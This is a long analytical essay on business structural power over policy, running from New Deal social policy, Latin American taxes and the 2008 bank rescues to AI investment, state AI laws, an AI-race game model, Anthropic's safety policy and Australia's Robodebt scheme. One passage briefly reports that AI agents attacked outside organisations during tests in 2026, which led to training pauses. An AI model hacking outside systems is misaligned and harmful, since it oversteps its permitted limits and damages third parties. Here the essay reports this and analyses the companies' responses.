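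The defeats are a serious problem for any theory that gives business a general veto. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, acknowledged that earlier research had struggled to reconcile the state's dependence on capital with how often business lost. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, had already proposed resolving this by treating structural power as variable. It is strong when officials believe that investors will leave, and weak when a company's assets are hard to move. Some policies hardly affect profits, and others help one industry at another's expense, so investors give no clear signal. Even when the signal is clear, officials learn only that investment is in danger. They still have to decide how to respond, and companies need lobbyists to influence that decision.

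### American states before and after the New Deal

Hacker and Pierson tested these ideas on the history of American social policy. Before the 1930s, individual states made most of this policy. A manufacturer could move between states more easily than between countries, and could still sell to the same customers. State commissions on social reform repeatedly advised delay because they feared that their state would lose business to its neighbours.

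The best evidence is which reforms passed. Compensation for injured workers spread quickly from 1910, and most employers wanted it because lawsuits over accidents were expensive and unpredictable. Pensions for poor mothers also spread. They cost little, and few people expected mothers of young children to take paid work, so employers had no reason to object. Old-age pensions were likely to be expensive, and by 1929 only six states had passed laws to provide them. These laws let counties opt out, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension under them.

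Then the Depression moved social policy to Washington. Employers could not escape a new federal payroll tax by crossing a state line, so they had to rely on lobbying in a hostile political climate. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and although employers later softened some of its effects, its broad framework survived. Block had explained the New Deal by saying that investors in a depression have little left to withhold. Hacker and Pierson's explanation rests instead on how far investors can move. Both conditions changed within a few years, so the American case alone cannot separate the two explanations, but the survival of Social Security after the economy recovered fits Hacker and Pierson's somewhat better.

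Their evidence does not separate the effect of fear of disinvestment from that of lobbying either. They quote the historian Roy Lubove, who blamed the failure of old-age pensions mainly on opposition inspired by business organisations. Courts also struck down some of the reforms that states passed. The evidence for structural power is that the pattern held across many kinds of reform, and that officials gave competition between states as their reason.

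Swenson's *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004) offers a competing account of the 1930s. He stresses that the New Deal Democrats depended on capitalists for money, which makes it less likely that the Democrats simply defeated them. He thinks some employers had something to gain. For example, a company that already paid for its workers' pensions might welcome a law that imposed the same cost on its lower-cost rivals.

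Hacker and Pierson warn that employers' later support for such a law is weak evidence that they wanted it in the first place. Companies may accept a law because they see no hope of repealing it, or reorganise their own benefits around it and come to like it. An employer who backed the milder of two bills in 1935 may have preferred neither. To settle the matter, historians need to know what employers wanted before reform looked inevitable.

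### Chile, Argentina and the fear of lower investment

Tasha Fairfield's *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* compares Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, where the rich have usually paid little tax. It draws on hundreds of interviews and on documents from the three countries. Argentina's government raised the corporate tax rate in steps from 20% to 35%, the highest in the region, even though capital could move freely out of the country in the 1990s. A theory based on capital mobility would predict low corporate taxes under those conditions. Argentina's revenue from direct taxes, such as those on income and profits, grew from less than 2% of national output in 1992 to almost 6% in 2005. Chile's corporate rate was still 17% in 2009.

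Fairfield attributes most of this contrast to politics. Chilean business owners were united and had close ties to right-wing parties, and governments seldom attempted more than marginal tax increases. Argentine owners were divided and had fewer such ties. She thinks capital mobility played at most a secondary role in keeping Chile's taxes low. An industry can also defend itself when it has little prospect of leaving. Argentina's farmers could not move their land abroad, and the government repeatedly raised taxes on agricultural exports from 2001 to 2007, but sustained protests by producers forced it to revoke another increase in 2008.

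Structural power played a larger part in Chile's 2014 tax reform. In *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), Fairfield reports that business owners in the richest 1% received at least 22% of Chile's national income but paid an average effective tax rate of about 15%. After mass student protests over education and inequality in 2011 and 2012, President Michelle Bachelet proposed a sweeping reform to pay for better schools. Business leaders warned that it would reduce investment and raise unemployment, and the government gave up core parts of the bill. A student leader complained that the people forecasting a slowdown could cause one by refusing to invest, a negotiating position he called "disgraceful for a democracy".

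Fairfield thinks the protests had broken business's implicit veto over tax policy, which is why the government could propose the reform at all. But no comparable movement supported the bill during the negotiations, when business won its concessions, largely because of its structural power.

In her account, officials acted on what they expected investors to do. Economists can honestly disagree about how a tax will affect investment, so officials have to decide whose forecast to trust. A lobbyist with technical expertise or a friend in the ministry may persuade them that a tax they had not worried about is dangerous. If they then withdraw it, fear of disinvestment is the immediate cause, but lobbying produced that fear. Companies can't produce it at will, however. They routinely warn that taxes will hurt investment, and governments often don't believe them.

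### Which banks could refuse a rescue

In the cases so far, officials worried about investors in general, but the 2008 banking crisis shows what a single company can do with a strong position. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compares how the two governments tried to put public money into their largest banks. Both governments wanted strong banks to take part as well as weak ones, because rescuing only the weak ones would have shown depositors which banks to avoid and left taxpayers holding the worst shares.

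In October 2008 the American Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed all of them to accept public capital. Some did not think they needed it, but they accepted because even a healthy American bank expected to earn most of its future income in the United States and could not risk defying its regulators there. Culpepper and Reinke argue that the bailout showed how vulnerable the banks were to the government, though many people saw it as proof that Wall Street controlled Washington. Because the government had put money into strong banks too, taxpayers received some of the gains when the banks recovered.

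The British government also wanted the whole industry to take part, but HSBC refused. It was a healthy bank and did most of its business outside Britain, so British regulators had less to threaten it with. Without HSBC the plan collapsed, and the government put its money into weaker banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland.

HSBC's power came from its position, since a bank that depended on its British business could hardly have taken the same risk. Its managers deliberately used that position to defeat a plan they disliked. Researchers usually contrast structural power with "instrumental" power, which covers lobbying, campaign money and other political activity. That distinction is based on where power comes from, so structural power can also be used deliberately, as it was in HSBC's refusal and the banker's remark to the minister at dinner.

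Woll (2016) reads the bank rescues differently. She found that differences in lobbying could not explain why some countries' bailouts were more generous to banks than others, and concluded that finance is strongest when it remains collectively inactive. If the banks do not organise a rescue, the government has to pay for one, because it cannot let the payment system fail. Woll is partly explaining something different from Culpepper and Reinke, since she asks who bears the cost of a rescue and they ask who can reject its terms. Her account also makes intent harder to judge, since banks may fail to organise because they are rivals or because their managers know that the state will step in.

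### States and companies depend on each other

Culpepper's general explanation for why business sometimes loses is that governments and businesses depend on each other. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), he points out that countries with larger financial sectors paid for larger bailouts relative to the size of their economies, as one would expect if they depended more on their banks. But the banks also depended on governments for access to customers. To predict who will give way, we have to compare what the company and the country would each lose if the company left. The same comparison applies to car makers and AI companies.

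Governments and companies can each change the other's options. Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, argue that the two compete over how easy it is for companies to leave. European privacy regulators extended their rules to data that companies handled abroad, so moving overseas no longer freed a company from them. In accounting, businesses used their influence over international standards to reduce the differences between European and American rules, which gave them more freedom to move. The structural limits on a government today may therefore result from deliberate action years earlier.

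Mutual dependence can explain almost any outcome, because after a dispute an observer can always say that the loser must have depended more on the winner. The idea is informative only if researchers measure dependence before they know the result, for example by calculating the share of a bank's revenue that comes from the country. Young (2015), in *Not by structure alone*, similarly defines "structural prominence" as a company's importance in its industry or economy, and asks separately whether prominent companies get what they want.

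Young applied this to companies' reactions to proposed securities regulations in the United States. He found evidence of structural power in the initial proposals, but a weaker and more conditional effect as the rules went through the policymaking process. Companies did best when they combined prominence with political activity. This agrees with Hacker and Pierson's view that fear of disinvestment has most of its effect early, by keeping some options off the agenda. Researchers who study only the final negotiations will therefore tend to overestimate the influence of lobbyists.

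### Separating fear, lobbying and belief

A minister who drops a tax on companies may fear that they will invest less. The companies' lobbyists may have persuaded her, or offered her party something in return. Or she may believe that the tax is bad policy and would reject it even if every company were certain to stay. Usually more than one of these reasons is present.

The studies distinguish governments' fear of losing investment from lobbying better than they distinguish either from officials' own beliefs. When American social policy moved from the states to Washington, employers could still lobby but could no longer threaten to move to another state, and they lost the fight over Social Security. The research on bank rescues compares large banks that all had access to ministers but differed in how much they needed the domestic market. Neither comparison is a clean experiment, because the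 Depression also discredited business and HSBC was healthier than several of its British rivals. But both suggest that the ability to leave gives businesses influence beyond what they get from access to officials.

Belief is harder to isolate because fear of disinvestment is itself a belief about what investors will do. Swank's figures would look the same whether a government feared investors or its economists favoured lower taxes on principle. Changes over time help a little. British regulators demanded more capital from banks after the crisis, although the banks repeated their old warning that this would reduce lending. Officials had become less willing to believe the warning, but they had also gained expertise and public support, so a change of belief is only part of the explanation.

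Ministry records can provide further evidence of whether a government changed its policy because of lobbying or fear of disinvestment. Suppose they show that the minister in the loan-officer case had supported the rule for years, and that her own economists forecast a loss of investment before any banker called. Fear of disinvestment would then be the best explanation for her retreat. But if the forecast used figures from the banks' association, lobbying would also be part of the explanation, even if the figures were right.

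## Investment and competition pressure on AI policy since 2025

Governments that want AI companies to build on their territory face much the same choice as the minister in the loan-officer case, but with far more money involved. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to make at least $640 billion in capital investments that year, mostly in data centres and chips. Their planned total rose to about $725 billion in the spring and as much as $745 billion in July. By October it had fallen to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because of any new law.

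### How much growth is at stake

Estimates of how much this spending adds to American growth differ by a factor of about four. The consultancy Capital Economics puts the contribution at roughly 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and expects about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 points of recent growth to the spending, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

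Part of the gap may come from imports. If an American company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate national output, so the purchase adds nothing to output until somebody uses the chips. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter of 2026. The lower estimate is therefore probably the better guide to what the construction boom directly adds to output.

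Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in that quarter, and that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%. An official who reads only these headline figures may overestimate what the country would lose if AI companies built less. Capital Economics thinks that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would reduce growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. American share prices have almost doubled in three years, and wealthy households have spent some of the gains, so a law that frightened shareholders could do more damage by lowering share prices than by reducing construction.

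Shareholders may lose confidence even without a new law. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Google, Meta and Amazon together had spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in. If investment falls in 2027, it may be because the companies ran short of money or patience, though regulation will be easy to blame.

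### Tax breaks and delays

More than 30 American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Under Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, governments that fear losing investment would grant such exemptions, but a tax break does not show that the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Abilene, Texas, gave one to a large data-centre campus that Oracle is developing, but the region also has plenty of wind and cheap gas. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city despite the tax break. The *Texas Tribune* put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The city's sales tax revenue rose by 34%, but rents rose by nearly half.

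The European Union has postponed its AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it presented the change as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. The missing standards would justify some delay even if no company had threatened to invest less, which makes the delay weaker evidence of investors' power.

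### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

The clearest attempt to remove obstacles to AI investment is the American campaign for pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June two House members proposed a three-year override. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the proposal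 as bipartisan.

The president's public case for the order rested partly on fear for investment. A few weeks before the order, he wrote on social media that AI investment was driving the economy and that overregulation by the states threatened it. But he had opposed tighter AI regulation before most of the spending began. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation.

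The technology industry also lobbied heavily. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claimed that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion was extra tax revenue it expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate appeals to officials' dependence on revenue, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that it rests on the group's own assumptions. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill.

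Conviction probably best explains the policy's direction, since it came first. The investment boom gave the president a stronger argument and a reason to hurry. Lobbying alone cannot explain the policy, because almost every senator had just voted against the same industry. But lobbying and belief are hard to separate inside the White House. David Sacks, whom the order put in joint charge of drafting the national framework, was a technology investor, and Miliband would have expected such an adviser to need little persuading.

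By December 2026 the campaign had produced no federal statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the leading House bill, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Governors of both parties also want to keep much of their authority over AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

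Colorado weakened its 2024 AI law in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had challenged the original law in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have pushed the state to change the law before any court ruled. But Polis had openly expressed reservations about the original law's effect on the technology industry when he signed it, and he might have weakened it anyway.

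### Laws that passed anyway

Other states went ahead with AI laws. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

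These laws are evidence against the idea that investment and competition pressure can block all AI regulation, but they required little that the leading companies were not already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding bill that would have exposed developers to more liability. His veto message mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Hacker and Pierson found a similar pattern in early American social policy, where cheap reforms passed and expensive ones stalled.

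Companies also find it harder to escape rules on AI models than rules on data centres. A company can build a data centre in another state, but New York's law covers powerful models offered in New York, wherever companies train them, so a company could avoid it only by giving up its customers there. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, warned in December 2026 that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. That threat is more believable from a small company than from one that needs New York's banks as clients.

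### Why Texas stopped approving data centres

Texas is a harder test because its governor delayed the investment itself. On August 3, 2026, Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the electricity grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded by pausing approvals to switch on data centres that use 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits.

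Texas had more offers of investment than it could accept, so fear of disinvestment did not prevent all this. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that projects in ERCOT's queue, most of them data centres, had requested more than 474 gigawatts, about five times Texas's record peak demand. Many of the requests were speculative, but the projects in ERCOT's top tier alone would need 66 gigawatts, more than two-thirds of that record. Such a state can turn away many investors before it loses a project that it could have supplied with power.

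Industry money and lobbying do not explain why Abbott imposed the pause, since the industry had every reason to lobby against it. He said he was protecting the reliability of the grid, water supplies and household electricity bills. Texans have taken the grid seriously since a winter storm in 2021 left millions without power, and Abbott had ordered a first review in June. But he acted most forcefully during an election campaign, when Republicans and Democrats across the state were fighting local projects. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed new rules. Electoral pressure is the best explanation for the timing, though he may well have been worried about the grid too.

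Block assumed that investment wins votes because it brings jobs. A data centre brings few permanent jobs for its cost, and it may raise its neighbours' rents and electricity bills. In Texas, officials' need for revenue therefore conflicted with their need for votes. This conflict may be common with AI investment, and it makes AI companies' structural power less secure than that of a carmaker such as Tesla in Brandenburg.

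Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the regulator began issuing permits again, although ERCOT's reports were not due until December 10. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* quotes campaigners who wanted the regulators to resign over the restart. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Permits may have restarted because Abbott no longer needed the votes, but the timing also fits his office's explanation. In late November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended, and Hinojosa takes office in January. Some developers are building their own power stations, which makes them less dependent on the grid connections the state can withhold.

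### A race that neither company wants

AI companies face pressure from each other as well as from investors. Suppose companies A and B can each either keep racing or pause the development of more powerful models until they have better safeguards. In the table, each pair of numbers shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
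| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two companies, A and B, can each pause or race. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing, because racing lets it take B's customers and staff. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Each company deliberately chooses to race, but neither intends the joint result, in which both get 1 although both would prefer to pause together and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

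Promising to pause does not help, because a company that expects its rival to keep a promise gains by breaking its own. Verification helps only if the rival can respond to what inspectors find. Suppose each company pauses on condition that the other does, and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret training run early enough for the rival to resume. A company that cheats gets a payoff of 4 if it is not caught and 1 if it is, so its expected payoff is 4 − 3*p*. If *p* is above one-third, this is less than the 3 it gets when both companies pause. Inspections must be more reliable when successful cheating is worth more. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed seven-ninths.

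A government could also fine companies that race. Any fine greater than 1 makes pausing the better choice for a company whatever its rival does, if the government can detect racing and collect the fine from every company that races. It might not be able to fine a developer in another country, and a single large company outside the agreement can restart the race.

These payoffs may be wrong. A company that cares about safety might value winning alone at only 2. It would then prefer to pause if its rival paused and race if its rival raced, so it should pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Two such companies could still race because each suspected the other would, but verification would reassure them without any threat of punishment.

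### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used similar reasoning when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

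The new policy makes delay depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. These promises suit a company that would pause if others did, as in the version of the game in which winning alone is worth only 2. They would constrain Anthropic little in a close race, however, because neither condition is likely to hold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

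PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic had presented the old commitment as unconditional, and that the policy could have said so if it had always depended on rivals. The objection is fair, since the value of an unconditional promise was that the company would keep it even when that became difficult. But the revision is also good evidence that competition weakens safeguards even in a company that did not want it to.

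### Requests for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. Gizmodo's *Anthropic sorta calls for pause on AI development* compares this to arms control. Anthropic thought verification would be difficult because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*).

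The following month, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the United States to help control the speed of development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter did not call for a halt. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most signatories wanted AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents did, but without a sudden and enormous acceleration.

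In the game, both companies gain if a government makes both pause, so a company may ask for rules even if business generally resists regulation. Asking for rules does not prove that either company would keep to a voluntary pause, because a company that planned to cheat would also want its rival to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step, a modest form of verification. Evaluators had started work at the company by November 30, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he calls for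 legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the pace of development and limits on AI systems that build their successors.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says rivals then take more interest in those practices. In the game, this would raise the payoff for pausing alone above 0. Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim and gives no figures for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead by example, and that this encourages others to race as well.

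### Companies that paused alone

Two companies paused some AI training in the summer of 2026 after their AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, although in the simple game-theory model no company would pause alone. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

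An accident makes racing less attractive, because another one could bring lawsuits, lost customers or stricter laws. If the expected loss is more than 1, it acts like a fine, and pausing becomes the better choice even if the rival carries on. The summer pauses are therefore consistent with the game, and suggest that companies will stop temporarily when their own systems frighten them and resume once they think they have fixed the problem. A pause of a few weeks may also be too short for a rival to gain much.

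Anthropic's later delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the six-week training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Conviction is a plausible motive, since the delays cost money. But they could also help Anthropic recruit staff and persuade Congress, and a company that thinks it is ahead sees less risk in waiting.

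Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19. Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay, so the announcement cannot have caused that fall. But shareholders who think a delay is too expensive can now sell, and a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for its next model.

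## How control over decisions can drain out of a public agency

Investors and rivals influence what a government decides, and similar pressures can change who inside the government makes the decisions, sometimes before any minister has thought about it. A benefits agency might buy software to sort its mail, then to flag suspicious claims, then to write its decision letters. Each purchase may have a sensible reason, but ten years later the agency's staff may be sending out decisions that none of them made or could explain.

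### Why agencies copy each other

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike, whether or not they become more efficient.

"Coercive" pressure comes from whoever supplies an organisation's money or legal authority. If a finance ministry cuts an agency's budget per claim and the number of claims stays the same, the agency has few ways to cope other than automating, even though the ministry never ordered it to. "Mimetic" pressure leads organisations to imitate others when they are uncertain. A director who cannot tell whether fraud-detection software works can see that the tax office uses it, and if it fails, she can say she followed accepted practice. "Normative" pressure comes from shared professional training. Managers who took the same courses and worked for the same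 consultancies tend to consider the same solutions competent.

In the same year, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a good test of imitation, a study of when American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where state law did not require the rules, the first cities to adopt them had local characteristics that gave them a reason to, but such characteristics did little to predict which cities followed later. Imitation would produce this pattern, but so would learning, if the later cities had seen that the rules worked. Similarity between agencies is therefore weak evidence that nobody judged the software on its merits. Knowing whether each agency tested it before buying it would help.

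DiMaggio and Powell also expected organisations to grow more like those they depend on. An agency that buys its software also takes on the supplier's categories and update schedule. Once its own programmers have left, it has to ask the supplier whether a new policy is possible and what it would cost. In December 2019 the High Court in London found that Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, contained errors that could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of branch operators over such shortfalls. Five years after the judgment, it was still using Horizon because it had struggled to replace it. A supplier can exploit this dependence by raising its price, but even if the supplier behaves well, the customer still can't easily leave.

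### From the official to the system

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, teachers and welfare workers, whose judgements in individual cases add up to policy. In "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers take this discretion away. Their main examples were the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines.

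In a street-level agency, an official meets the applicant, reads the file and decides how the rule applies. Her discretion lets her be generous to one applicant and prejudiced against the next. In a screen-level agency, she types the facts into a form, and the software takes her through fixed questions and proposes an answer. She can still disagree, but a case that does not fit the form means extra work. Much of her discretion has passed to the people who designed the questions.

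In a system-level agency, the software issues the decision. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner and sends the fine, and no officer considers whether a warning would be enough. The remaining staff maintain the system, answer questions and handle objections. Discretion belongs to the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turn the law into code. They decide what counts as income, how long a citizen has to reply and what happens if the citizen misses the deadline. Bovens and Zouridis worried that such choices can work like legislation even though no parliament has debated them.

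Citizens may gain when software makes an agency's decisions, because it can treat like cases alike and its programmers have never met the applicants. The public keeps its influence if elected politicians can find out what the code does and change it. Machine learning makes this harder because designers choose the data and the goal, but nobody writes the rule that separates one applicant from another. A minister who asks who chose that rule may get no useful answer.

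### What Robodebt calculated

Australia's Robodebt scheme moved the Department of Human Services most of the way from the first of these arrangements to the last. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover money from people who had understated their earnings while on benefits. Under the old system, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a compliance officer would usually contact the person and look for information elsewhere. If the officer still could not establish what the person had earned each fortnight, the department used an average. Under Robodebt, the department used the average for everyone who failed to respond, without an officer searching first.

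Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights, but the tax office's records show only her total for the year, A$26,000. Robodebt's software would divide this by 26 and attribute A$1,000 to every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. Because benefits fall as earnings rise, she would seem to owe most of what she had received. She could rebut this with evidence such as payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and her old employer might have closed. If she did not reply, the department would demand the money.

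Averaging income is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that averaging was often inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. In extracts from its report published by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group, the Commission criticises later legal advice that assumed anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. A person could be charged a penalty based on that assumption.

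The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The department collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The government that set up the inquiry put the number of victims at more than 500,000, which presumably includes people who never paid (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

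### Four years of objections

By the end of 2016, newspapers and critics were attacking the scheme's accuracy, and some suggested it was illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging. But a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt and left the formula in place for everyone else. Under the old system, an official who kept losing appeals might have changed how she handled the next case, whereas Robodebt's software would apply the same formula until somebody rewrote it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended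 publishing the tribunal's important social security decisions and setting up a system to bring them to the attention of the head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told it that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, and Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

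Robodebt is evidence of how long a bad automated rule can stay in force even when people have the means to correct it. It is a poor example of permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, because Australians could still undo the scheme. They had courts, newspapers and elections, and their government needed their taxes and votes. Nothing in the software prevented ministers from switching it off on any day of those four years.

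### Pressure and deception

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that only the flawed method, automatic averaging, could deliver the savings in the budget proposal, and that other departments, especially Finance, must have understood this. Any later objection to averaging therefore also threatened savings that the government had already counted.

Ministers had little chance of discovering for themselves that Robodebt was unlawful. It was part of one of 51 proposals in the social services budget alone. Before the 2015 budget, the cabinet's spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members worked mainly from summaries written by the Department of Finance and seldom looked closely at the attachments. This routine was likely to let an unlawful scheme through whenever the departments' advice was wrong, although nobody designed it to do so.

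Individual officials also made choices. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal in 2015. He told them the proposal would not use averaging and deleted references to averaging from the text. The commission also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and said there was not enough admissible evidence to prove criminal offences. The commission needed thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses to reach even these findings.

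The evidence doesn't clearly show that Withnell's deception caused the scheme. By the time the cabinet committee approved the proposal, at least two of the officials he had misled knew that it used averaging and had come to accept that it was lawful. Wilson's deception may have mattered more, because a critical report from the Ombudsman could have ended the scheme while it was already paused.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015. He said he had been told that averaging was an established practice, and the Goulburn Post reports that the Royal Commission rejected this evidence as "untrue". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that averaging had long been used as a last resort. It concluded that he could reasonably rely on his department's advice, but did not decide whether anyone had told him the practice was established. It also accepted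 that he had not said he wanted to avoid changing the law.

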